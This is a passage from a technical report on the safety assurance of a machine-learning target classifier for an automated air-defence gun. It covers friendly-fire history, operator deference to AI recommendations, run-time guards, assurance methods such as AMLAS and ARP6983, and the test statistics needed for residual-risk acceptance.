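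- The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising generic threats, with little on false alarms.
- The crew believed that a missile was about to hit them, so refusing to fire seemed to put their own lives at risk.

The missing IFF reply was also a shared cause of failure. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and its crew did not know. The Patriot's software counted the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the soldiers then treated it as confirmation. An unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used could have given the soldiers a second way to identify the aircraft, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery.

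*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures and rules of engagement. For a hazard analyst, this is more worrying than a finding of negligence, because another crew following the same procedures might well have fired too, so replacing the crew may not remove the hazard.

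On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that military investigators traced the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries and a command post. Having several groups involved did not prevent his death. Adding people helps only if they have different information or a different reason to doubt.

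The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reported that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The board thought that the some 60 Patriot units in the field could have had millions of occasions to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could kill someone.

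The board recommended giving operators more control, and recognised that this would require new software, displays and training. It also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. If the gun's team relied on radio replies to protect helicopters, it should ask how often those replies fail in ordinary service.

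Friendly fire remains a problem. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, an escort ship shot down a US Navy jet during the carrier Truman's Middle East deployment, which began in 2024.

### The 2026 debate about AI-assisted targeting

The US debate in 2026 is mostly about software that recommends targets to people. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. They also cite press reports that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, and that it got information to commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days this had once taken.

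It is much less clear whether people still check the recommendations properly. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. On 2 November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. These warnings and questions are good reasons to investigate, but they are not evidence that a particular check failed. Oliverio's report also links to coverage of a deadly strike on a school in Iran, but the strike's mention in this debate does not establish that AI chose the target or that an officer approved it without reviewing it.

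Claims about Israel's use of similar software in Gaza are also disputed. A reader of Schneier's post quoted a passage from the Israeli study about reports that operators approved some targets from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably wrong, and attribute the results to the confidence level that human commanders chose to accept.

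An analyst can use the workload figures without settling these disputes. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people identify 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system produces 50 a day. One officer who reviewed all 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each, even without breaks. Staff cuts have a similar effect. If 20 people now handle the work of 2,000, each is responsible for 100 times as much. The programme should show which of the old checks people still perform.

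### Advisory software that operators nearly always follow

An index of 3 for the gun's "advice only" design assumes that the operator really decides whether to fire. If operators fire at almost everything labelled "drone", the label has nearly the same effect as in automatic mode, and the team should give the classifier an index of 1.

To find out whether operators are checking the classifier's labels, the team has to measure the share of wrong labels they reject. To do this, it has to plant known errors in exercises without telling operators where they are. Some trials should have no label, so that the team can separate deference to the classifier from mistakes operators would make without it. A high rate of agreement does not prove that operators have stopped thinking, because they should agree with a classifier that is nearly always right. A log with 1,000 approvals and no refusals could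 come from a careful operator or from one who never looks at the picture.

The result will probably depend on the weather. Suppose operators reject 80% of wrong labels in clear air but only 10% in dust. About 1.5 of the gun's 7.3 wrong labels a year occur in clear air and 5.8 in dust, so operators would follow:

1.5 × 0.2 + 5.8 × 0.9 = about 5.5 wrong labels a year

A team that ran its trials only in clear air would expect 7.3 × 0.2, or about 1.5.

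MIL-STD-882E sets no minimum number of errors that an operator must catch to count as a safeguard. The programme should choose one before the trials and apply it to the worst condition in which it plans to use the gun. If operators fall short of that minimum in dust, the team can accept the higher index or stop displaying the label when the picture's contrast is low. Hiding the label would at least make it obvious that the operator needs another source of information.

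### Guards and run-time monitoring

A guard applies the same rule to every shot and does not become complacent. Engineers call the general approach run-time monitoring, or run-time assurance when it includes a fallback. It usually works as follows:

1. Before the learned component's output takes effect, a monitor compares the output and the state of the system with limits that engineers have set in advance.
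2. If everything is within the limits, the monitor lets the output through.
3. If anything is outside them, the monitor blocks the output and hands control to a fallback, a simpler function that engineers can verify thoroughly.
4. The fallback stays in control until defined conditions for returning are met.

This makes the proof of safety depend on three smaller parts, the monitor, the switch and the fallback, instead of on the classifier. The monitor must also act early enough for the fallback to work. An aircraft's monitor has to take over while the aircraft still has enough height to pull up. The gun cannot recall a shell, so its monitor must finish every check before the gun fires its first round and repeat them during firing.

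The gun could fall back to holding fire, but that may let a drone through. It could instead require operator approval, but that safeguard is weakest in dust. A third option is a conventional rule that allows automatic fire only in a low sector where the base has banned friendly flights. That sector would need its own hazard analysis, since a lost helicopter or a paraglider might still enter it.

#### Flight tests with the X-62A

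The best-known flight tests of a machine-learning pilot with a safeguard used the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. In April 2024, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced that machine-learning software had flown it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but did not need to during the dogfights.

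This is encouraging evidence about the AI but much weaker evidence about the safeguard, because a test in which the safeguard never has to act cannot show whether it would have acted in time. The safety pilots were also better placed to intervene than the gun's operator, with their own view from the cockpit, long training and clear authority to take over.

The gun's team needs a test that deliberately creates the dangerous situation. With the gun unloaded, the team could fly a friendly uncrewed aircraft through the field of fire, feed the system the label "drone" and count how often the guard blocks the command.

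### What independence requires

Running the guard on a separate computer is not enough to make it independent. The team has to look for anything that could disable the guard at the same time as the classifier makes an error:

| Shared cause | How both protections could fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Dust blurs the picture and leads pilots to leave the corridor | Switch off automatic fire in dust |
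| Radar data | A position error points the camera at the wrong part of the sky and places a helicopter outside its corridor | Give the guard a second source of position |
| Power supply | A voltage drop dims the picture and stops the guard from loading its map | Separate supplies; block fire if the guard has no valid map |
| Software updates | One faulty release changes both the classifier and the guard | Separate release and testing |
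| Enemy action | Jamming delays the latest flight plans while a decoy confuses the classifier | Block fire if the map is too old; test with deliberate deception |

The calculation below shows why this matters. It assumes that the gun is in automatic mode, and counts every mislabelled track that passes the guard as an engagement:

engagements a year = wrong labels a year × share of those that the guard misses

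The gun encounters 14,600 friendly tracks a year, and its classifier mislabels 7.3 of them. If the guard misses 1 track in 100, independently of the classifier's errors, 7.3 × 0.01 = 0.073 wrong labels get through each year, or about one every 14 years. If the guard misses 20% of the tracks that the classifier gets wrong, 7.3 × 0.2 = 1.46 get through each year, or about one every 250 days, which is 20 times as many.

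Both results are compatible with the same test report on the guard. Suppose pilots always stay in their corridors in clear air, but a quarter of friendly aircraft leave them in dust. The guard then performs like this:

| Condition | Friendly tracks a year | Share the guard misses | Wrong labels a year | Wrong labels that pass the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 14,016 | 0% | About 1.5 | 0 |
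| Dust | 584 | 25% | 5.84 | 1.46 |
| All conditions | 14,600 | 1% | 7.3 | 1.46 |

The guard misses 146 friendly tracks a year, exactly 1 in 100, so a supplier could accurately report a miss rate of 1%. A team that multiplied that rate by the classifier's error rate would underestimate the number of engagements by a factor of 20.

The team therefore has to test the guard on the tracks that the classifier got wrong. The team has recordings of 30 such tracks and can replay them through the guard in a few minutes. If the guard lets six of them through, the team should abandon the 1% figure, although 30 cases are too few to give a precise replacement.

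Adding a check for the shared cause can help more than improving the guard. The rule that switches off automatic fire when contrast is low would prevent most of the 1.46 engagements a year, since in this example they all happen in dust. If the rule missed a quarter of the dusty pictures, about 0.37 engagements a year would remain, still five times the estimate for a fully independent guard.

### Signs that a programme has understated control authority

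A reviewer who sees any of the following should ask the programme to justify its category again:

- The category changed but the design did not. For example, a new document describes the classifier as "advising" the fire-control computer, which still fires on every label.
- Operators approve faster than they could check. If studying the picture takes four seconds and the typical approval takes two, most operators are approving the label.
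- Nobody has ever refused a recommendation, and no exercise has included planted errors.
- Everything on the operator's screen comes from the classifier or its camera.
- Doing nothing leads to a shot, or an operator who holds fire has to write a report while one who approves does not.
- The programme calculated the benefit of a safeguard by multiplying two average failure rates.
- Crews can bypass the guard and often do, perhaps because it blocks too many shots at real drones.
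- The safety case counts on an operator whom the staffing plan also assigns to watch the radio, the gate and a second gun.

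## Meeting the required rigor when the code cannot be analysed line by line

As long as the gun has an automatic mode, its classifier has a criticality index of 1, and MIL-STD-882E requires engineers to analyse the classifier's requirements, architecture, design and code. *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) lists questions that the Navy's weapons safety office wanted the research to answer. One is what code analysis means for a neural network when even the developer has a limited understanding of how it works. The paper also lists stakeholders, including safety engineers who know that an AI function affects safety but have no set of tasks for it, and users who assume that the weapon is safe.

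### What code analysis and structural coverage check

Engineers analyse code to confirm that every part serves a requirement and that the program does nothing else. Aircraft developers must specify a system's behaviour explicitly and trace it down to the source code, according to AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration.

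Structural coverage, a related measure for testing, is the share of the code's structure that the tests have run. The civil guidance DO-178C requires a strict form of it, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for level A software. MIL-STD-882E requires in-depth safety testing but doesn't specify a measure, so a contract can adopt MC/DC to make the requirement definite.

A decision is a point where the program chooses between two paths, and a condition is one of the true-or-false statements behind the choice. For MC/DC, the tests have to show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Suppose the corridor guard blocks fire if the target is inside a corridor or the map is too old. Three tests are enough:

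| Test | Target inside a corridor? | Map too old? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Block fire |
| 2 | No | Yes | Block fire |
| 3 | No | No | Allow fire |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in the target's position, and tests 2 and 3 only in the age of the map. Tests 1 and 3 alone would satisfy a less strict measure, because together they produce both results. But if a programmer mistakenly compared the map's age in days with a limit of 24 hours, the guard would accept maps up to 24 days old. Only test 2, with a map two days old, would reveal the mistake. For a decision with ten independent conditions, MC/DC needs about 11 tests, whereas trying every combination would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

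The same measure provides almost no evidence about the classifier, because it tracks which code the tests run, and the label depends on the learned parameters. In many image classifiers, the learned part contains one decision, which the program repeats millions of times. If a sum is above zero, the program passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. A single picture will normally produce both outcomes, so one test could achieve full coverage. It would do so even if the parameters were random numbers, or if the engineers had trained the network with every helicopter labelled "drone".

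Researchers have proposed counting how many of the network's units a set of tests activates. This can reveal parts of the network that no test has used. But individual units have no requirements of their own, so a high count doesn't show that the tests included the dangerous pictures.

Only the parameters cannot be analysed line by line, and engineers can still analyse the software around them. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) describes a design for air-to-air refuelling in which conventional code resizes the camera picture, a network finds the aircraft in it, and more conventional code converts the aircraft's position back to the original picture. If the gun had a similar last step, a mistake there could attach the label "drone" to a helicopter next to the drone, but a reviewer could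 find that mistake by reading the code.

### The Navy's fourteen tasks

The most detailed American substitute comes from Bruce Nagy's research for the Navy's weapons safety office, which grew out of the study of delivery robots. Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, divides development into five stages: requirements (1), architecture (2), algorithm design (3), coding (4), and test and evaluation (5). Nagy's accompanying slides (2022) assign 14 tasks to these stages:

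| Task | What the team does | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Type of function | Checks whether developers build the function from approximations or samples | 1 |
| 2. Need for machine learning | Explains why conventional code would be a worse fit | 1 |
| 3. Need for autonomy | Explains why the function needs its level of autonomy | 1 |
| 4. Development practice | Answers set questions, for example on missing data and human oversight | 1, 2, 5 |
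| 5. Training set alignment | Ranks the features that should identify each class, as a baseline for judging the training data | 1, 2, 4 |
| 6. Sources of features | Groups the ranked features by importance and by whether the data will be available on a mission | 1, 2, 4 |
| 7. Data generation | Asks whether the data is sufficient and has realistic clutter | 1, 2, 4 |
| 8. Separate test data | Sets aside randomly chosen data before any developer uses it | 1, 5 |
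| 9. Missing and sparse data | Compares the required amounts of data and success rates with the actual ones | 1, 3, 5 |
| 10. Confusion matrix | Counts how often each kind of object receives each label | 3, 5 |
| 11. Performance curve | Summarises the trade-off between kinds of error as the threshold changes | 3, 4, 5 |
| 12. Bias and variance | Looks for a model that is neither too simple nor too closely fitted to the training data | 3 |
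| 13. Subsystem hazard analysis | Analyses the function's hazards in a set format | 3, 4, 5 |
| 14. Algorithm practice | Discusses good practice for the chosen algorithm | 3, 4, 5 |

The gun's team could learn something new from Tasks 5 and 6. In Task 5, experts might rank the rotor as the best sign of a helicopter, followed by its outline and size. The team could then check how many training images show a rotor clearly. Task 6 would show that the system relies on the camera for both the rotor and the outline, so dust hides both at once, while the radar could still measure the size.

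A team can easily complete other tasks without learning much. Test data chosen at random from a collection without snow will also lack snow, however carefully the team keeps it from developers. The performance curve in task 11 covers every threshold, but the gun uses only one, firing automatically when the score is above 0.95. A classifier with a better overall result could make more errors at that threshold. Tasks 4, 7 and 14 are discussions, so their value depends on who takes part and whether anyone turns the answers into requirements.

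The number of tasks depends on how much confidence the programme wants. Nagy recommends all 14 tasks across all five stages for level 1. Level 2 omits the coding stage, level 3 also omits algorithm design, and level 4 includes only requirements and testing. Level 5 includes only the first four tasks, at the requirements stage. If each task is counted once for every stage in which it is performed, the totals for levels 1 to 5 are 32, 26, 18, 14 and 4.

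The levels resemble the five criticality indices, and moving from 1 to 2 removes coding work in both schemes, but Nagy does not link the two schemes. At level 1, the coding stage consists of tasks 5, 6, 7, 11, 13 and 14. The substitute for reading the code is therefore mostly further work on the data, performance and hazards, and no task requires interpreting the parameters.

Nagy recommends putting much of this into an AI development plan that the contractor must deliver, so that a programme can demand the evidence before testing begins. His treatment of deception is weaker, because he recognises that attacks on a learned component affect confidence in the model but does not consider them a system safety issue. For the gun they clearly are one, since an enemy who can make a drone look friendly can get it past the gun to the barracks.

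The tasks came from an invented system, so there is no mishap record by which to judge whether they work. The Pentagon has nevertheless begun to train engineers in the general approach. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, outline an introductory course that teaches students to identify evidence that a programme has completed its AI level-of-rigor tasks. Another lesson covers a criticality index for AI and machine-learning functions.

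### The A-P-T Research process

A-P-T Research, an engineering company in Alabama, starts from the level of rigor. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, describe how its engineers first determine the level, then use it to set the depth of four analyses:

- The system analysis covers what the component is for and how its results reach dangerous functions. For the gun, this means following the label from the classifier to the trigger.
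- The operating domain analysis compares the conditions of use with the training and test data. It should also verify that limits stop the system from working outside its domain, such as a rule that switches off automatic fire in snow.
- The data analysis covers the origin, quality and quantity of the data, and what people did to clean it. If someone deleted blurred pictures as poor quality, for example, the dusty ones may have gone with them.
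- The model analysis looks at whether the network is too simple or too complex for its task, and how it responds to hazardous and harmless inputs.

The engineers then assess how errors could pass between the component and the rest of the system. They reduce excess risk by improving the data or adding guards, and test whether the changes work.

Devoid and Middendorf usefully point out that software engineers assigned to safety work may not know how to judge training data, so the team needs people trained in data analysis. They are less convincing when they treat AI outputs as nondeterministic, because a trained classifier's outputs are normally repeatable, though hard to predict.

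The process specifies where to look but sets no minimum amount of analysis for each level. At the highest level, one team could examine 500 images and another 50,000, and both could claim to have done a deep analysis. Devoid and Middendorf call the process "robust yet cost-effective" but report no project in which it prevented mishaps or saved money.

### Air Force guidance on "complex functions"

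The US Air Force leaves more to negotiation for aircraft. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) covers every aircraft system the Air Force owns, leases, operates or modifies. It uses the term "complex functions" for software that relies on learning or adaptive algorithms instead of behaviour that programmers set in advance.

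According to the advisory, such functions typically do not meet every one of the Air Force's expectations for verifying safety-critical software. Programme offices may therefore need special architectures, tailored standards and tailored ways of showing compliance. The Center recommends that they consult its specialists early in development.

The advisory does not provide a set of substitute tasks. It leaves the programme office and the specialists to agree on the evidence, grades criticality only by separating safety-critical functions from the rest, and presents no results on safety. Its main practical value is early consultation. Suppose a team planned to mount the gun's classifier on an aircraft. If it learned before designing the aircraft that the network needed an independent monitor, it could allow for the space, power and second sensor. The same advice might be too expensive to follow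 after the design was complete.

### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building an assurance case for a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the safety requirements that the system places on it.
2. Turn these into requirements for the model, including its performance and its robustness to changes in the input.
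3. Show that the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Show that the developers chose and trained the model appropriately.
5. Verify the model with data that its developers have not used.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once it is part of the system.

Each stage produces an argument and the evidence for it. For example, the gun's team might claim that the classifier mislabels no more than 1 in 5,000 friendly tracks in clear air. The recordings, with 6 errors in 57,600 clear-air tracks, support the claim if aircraft at the new base look like those in the recordings. A reviewer can challenge that assumption or ask who labelled the tracks. The team could not make the same claim for dust, where the measured error rate is 1 in 100.

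AMLAS has no fixed table of tasks by criticality, so people have to judge whether the argument is strong enough for the risk, as with other assurance cases. As one remedy, a Navy team that includes Nagy suggests combining AMLAS with the level-of-rigor tasks and asking whether weak rigor undermines the argument (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024, *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*). The team also wants commanders to ask whether the place where they plan to use a system resembles the conditions in its training data.

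This combination is sensible because the tasks supply evidence and the argument shows why that evidence is relevant. But a complete AMLAS case shows only that developers have an argument and evidence for it. To find out whether such cases reduce mishaps, someone would have to compare the service records of systems with and without them. Lange and colleagues themselves say that the testing and verification of machine learning is "not settled science".

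### Learning assurance in aviation

European civil aviation has the most detailed development process for machine learning, called learning assurance. De Cacqueray and colleagues trace it to a 2020 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing going up the right. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. The first V covers the data, the training and the tests of the trained model. In the second, engineers put the model into working software and hardware and check it again.

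A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is turning this process into a standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported that the two organisations had found existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. One reason, according to their presentation on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is that people cannot directly trace a trained model's low-level design to its intended functions.

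The standard's answer is to trace requirements to data. De Cacqueray and colleagues, who work at Airbus Defence and Space, show how this would work for the refuelling camera:

1. The system must work under clear and cloudy skies.
2. The learned component must therefore work on sunny and cloudy mornings and on sunny and cloudy afternoons.
3. Each of these four conditions must make up 25% of the images in the training set and the main test sets.
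4. Each image must carry a record of its lighting, so that a reviewer can count them.

For the gun, a reviewer could trace the "all weather" requirement to the number of snowy images in the data, which is zero. Traceability to data is weaker than traceability to code, because having enough snowy images does not show what the classifier learned from them. The process therefore also needs separate tests of how the model handles new data, noise and obstructed views.

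Splitting the tests equally between conditions also makes the overall error rate misleading. If half of the gun's test tracks were dusty, the overall rate would be 0.5 × 1/100 + 0.5 × 1/9,600, or about 1 in 200. That is ten times the same classifier's rate at a base where 4% of tracks are dusty. The equal split provides enough tests in rare conditions, but the team should report the error rate for each condition separately.

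#### A limit on severity

The committee varies the objectives with the safety effect, but developers can't use the first issue above development assurance level C. The committee explains this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The first issue covers only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) for models that don't learn in service. It excludes human factors and information security. A second issue will cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

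Level C is two steps below level A, which large passenger aircraft need if a failure would be catastrophic. The ceiling may still allow some uses with catastrophic failures, because in many small aircraft such a failure may require only level C, as EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes in a discussion of lower-risk software. The levels don't correspond exactly to the military criticality indices, but a classifier that can fire a gun at a helicopter is far from the kind of function the committee has in mind.

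#### Whether the standard is out

ARP6983/ED-324 was still a draft in the latest account that gives its status. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, gave a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 and working through about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot. EUROCAE's annual report then gave the third quarter of 2026. *NEWSblog September 2026* (Taylor, 2026) links to six EUROCAE notices from that month, none of which announces the standard. This is weak evidence that EUROCAE missed the third-quarter target, so a programme should check the SAE and EUROCAE catalogues before citing the standard in a contract.

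The European rules are also unfinished. EASA published its first proposal on AI in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September 2026 and that a second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA has also proposed a third issue of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

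#### Military difficulties

EASA's rules do not cover military aircraft, but armed forces often adapt civil standards. De Cacqueray and colleagues applied the process to two hypothetical military systems, the refuelling camera and a drone that recognises targets. They concluded that it could be applied to both, and identified several difficulties:

- Secrecy. A customer may not tell the supplier where or how it will use the system, so the supplier could define the wrong operating domain. For the gun, the army might withhold the helicopters' approach routes.
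- Scarce data. Secrecy and the small number of flights leave few real images, and developers have to generate others by computer.
- Deception. An enemy may use decoys or jam an infrared sensor. In the target recognition example, 10% of the images in most of the data sets contain decoys, as do 40% of those in the robustness test.
- Speed. New threats may require updates more often than civil certification expects, and each update could need a new approval.

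They suggest involving the customer in training the model, using synthetic data, training and testing against deception, and changing the framework to allow faster updates. Involving the customer is probably the most useful of these for the gun, because synthetic data won't help if the supplier doesn't know which helicopters to simulate.

The examples are a modest test of the process because the refuelling camera is at level D and the target recogniser at level E, the lowest. De Cacqueray and colleagues chose level E because a human operator makes the decisions, but a wrong label can contribute to a wrong strike if the operator accepts it. Under MIL-STD-882E, that function would be unlikely to qualify as having no safety impact. The two cases show that engineers can write the requirements, but not that a system built this way has fewer mishaps.

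### A set of tasks for each criticality index

The table below is the author's synthesis of these methods and does not come from any standard. Its tasks add to the normal ones for the software around the model. Each row includes everything in the rows below it, so index 1 requires all the tasks.

| Index | Data | Model | Robustness | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect test data at sites that supplied no training data | Show that the error rate is below a set limit in every permitted condition; confirm that the installed model gives the same outputs as the tested one | Have a separate team try to deceive the system | An outside organisation reviews the data, the tests and the argument before each release |
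| 2 | Trace each operating requirement to a number of images; check how people cleaned the data | Justify the model against a simpler method; compare scores with measured accuracy in each condition | Increase dust, blur and other disturbances in steps until the model fails; try unfamiliar objects | People outside the development team keep the test data and run the tests |
| 3 | Count the images for each condition; fill gaps or exclude the condition | Report errors by condition and by type of object | Test at the edges of the operating domain | Someone outside the development team checks a sample of labels |
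| 4 | Record where the data came from; keep test data separate | Report the error rate and the number of tests behind it | Test the expected worst condition | A safety engineer reads the results |

Index 3 already requires errors to be reported for each condition, because the standard's own tasks would let an advisory classifier pass after being tested only on 2,000 daylight pictures. Only index 1 requires outside review, because specialists are expensive and scarce. A programme using an unfamiliar method might want outside review at index 2 as well.

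Using the figures from the earlier examples, the team would find the following for the gun's classifier at index 1:

| Task | Evidence so far | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Data for each condition | No images of snow | Switch off automatic fire in snow |
| Error limit in dust, set at 1 in 1,000 | 24 errors in 2,400 tracks, or 1 in 100 | Switch off automatic fire in dust |
| Error limit in clear air, set at 1 in 10,000 | 6 errors in 57,600 tracks, or 1 in 9,600 | The classifier narrowly misses the limit; improve it and test it again on new tracks |
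| Scores compared with accuracy | A helicopter in dust received 0.97 | Adjust the scores, then repeat the comparison |
| Deception | No tests | Fly drones with altered outlines |
| Outside review | None | Arrange it before fielding |

Engineers can analyse the code of the surrounding software as usual. The remaining work, mostly collecting recordings and finding out what each one shows, could take months.

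The team should set the limits before it sees the results. Otherwise it might relax the clear-air limit to 1 in 9,000 so that the classifier appears to meet it. Even the original limit would allow more than one wrong label a year on the gun's 14,016 clear-air tracks, so the case for automatic fire would still depend on the guard.

### Can data and tests justify the top index?

Some engineers and regulators would not rely on a learned component for the most dangerous functions, even if the developers completed every substitute task. The ceiling in ARP6983/ED-324 reflects this view. The Air Force's call for special architectures and AVSI's interest in run-time monitors are in line with it, since both involve making the system safe through the design around the network. AVSI concluded that a simple monitor could keep a system adequately safe if it detected and intercepted dangerous behaviour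 quickly enough. On this view, the gun's team should reduce the classifier's authority, for example by adding an independent guard.

The other view is that enough evidence about data and performance can meet the required rigor. Nagy's scheme sets no maximum severity, and a programme that completes every task reaches the level he labels "Highly Confident". A-P-T's process and AMLAS also set no fixed point at which developers must stop using machine learning. Even the committee behind ARP6983/ED-324 judges the safety of machine learning by its performance against thresholds, although it limits where developers may apply that principle.

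Supporters of the second view can fairly object to a double standard. MIL-STD-882E accepts code analysis and testing for conventional software without requiring a failure probability or proof that these tasks reduce mishaps. Engineers who trust a careful process for code could also trust one for data. But conventional aircraft software has been in service for decades. A reviewer can also read the corridor guard's rule and work out what it will do at untested positions, which isn't possible with the classifier.

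Testing can't easily fill that gap. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier mislabels fewer than one friendly track in a million, the team would need about three million tracks without an error. At 14,600 tracks a year, one base would take about 205 years. A hundred bases could collect that many in about two years by running the classifier without connecting it to a gun. But if the engineers retrained it every three months, those bases would record only 365,000 tracks for each version, enough to show an error rate below about 1 in 120,000. These figures assume that the enemy doesn't change the conditions in the meantime.

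The case for relying on evidence is much stronger when the component has few inputs. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small network obeys a rule, such as never commanding a turn above a certain angle, for every possible input. A camera image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and nobody can write "this is a helicopter" as a rule about their values. A learned component in a sealed factory, with fixed lighting and no enemy, would also be easier to justify than the gun's classifier because its engineers could list and sample nearly all the conditions it would face.

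Reducing authority has drawbacks too, because a guard that blocks too many shots lets drones through. Existing civil aviation rules let components share responsibility. In some designs, a component that could contribute to a catastrophic failure can be level C if an independent level A component protects against that failure. Engineers must still demonstrate the independence, which is difficult for the gun in dust.

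The evidence favours the cautious view for weapons like the gun. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government report, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such technology with confidence. The team doesn't have to settle that question for the gun, because the classifier has already failed its limits in dust and clear air and has no data for snow. The team could reasonably keep the classifier to aim the camera and warn the operator, but let it trigger automatic fire only when a conventional check of the object's size and speed, based on radar data, also identifies it as a small drone.

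## Estimating the remaining risk, accepting it and repeating the analysis after changes

Before anyone uses the gun near friendly aircraft, a named official has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures. The official needs a severity and a probability. The severity is easy to assign because shooting down a crewed helicopter is Catastrophic. The team estimates the probability mostly from tests, and a test of a few thousand tracks supports a much weaker claim than its result suggests.

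### How many trials a claim needs

Let p be the true chance that the classifier mislabels a friendly track. It labels one track correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent tracks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A test without errors is good evidence that the true rate is below p only if a classifier with rate p would seldom pass it. By convention, "seldom" means 5% of the time, which statisticians call 95% confidence:

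(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. The number of trials is therefore:

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

To claim fewer than 1 error in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 tracks without a mistake. Each error raises the number:

| Errors in the test | Tracks needed to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
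| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The team has to choose the size of the test in advance. The formula no longer holds if the team keeps testing until it gets a run without errors, or stops counting an error because someone has since fixed its cause.

The classifier's original test had one error in 2,000 tracks. A classifier with a true rate near 1 in 420 would do that well or better in 5% of such tests, so the team cannot rule that rate out. The gun might therefore mislabel about 35 friendly tracks a year, five times as many as the team expected. The later recordings give tighter limits:

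| Condition | Errors | Measured rate | Highest rate the test leaves open | Wrong labels a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 6 in 57,600 | 1 in 9,600 | About 1 in 4,900 | 2.9 |
| Dust | 24 in 2,400 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 71 | 8.2 |
| Snow | No tracks | Unknown | No limit | Unknown |

A claim that the classifier mislabels fewer than 1 in 5,000 friendly tracks in clear air would fall just short of 95% confidence, even though the measured error rate is only slightly more than half that limit.

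These limits also hold only if the tracks are independent. A classifier that misreads a helicopter's outline once will probably do so again, so fifty passes by one helicopter provide less evidence than fifty independent tests. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tracks by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tracks per aircraft and r is the correlation between results for the same aircraft. If the first 2,000 tracks came from 40 aircraft, with 50 tracks each, and r were 0.1, the divisor would be 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The test would then be equivalent to about 340 independent tracks, and even a result with no errors would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 1 in 110.

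### From wrong labels to mishaps

The official has to accept the risk of a mishap, of which the classifier's error rate is only one part. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that a module's technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and advises programme offices to keep revising their measures with testers and operators.

An appendix to MIL-STD-882E gives example figures for the probability levels. A mishap is Remote if its probability over an item's life is below one in a thousand, and Occasional if it is between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. For a Catastrophic mishap, one in a thousand is the boundary between a Serious and a High risk.

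Suppose the team tries to show a probability below one in a thousand for the first ten years only. The gun would meet 14,600 × 10 = 146,000 friendly tracks, so the allowed probability per track is:

0.001 ÷ 146,000 = about 7 in a billion

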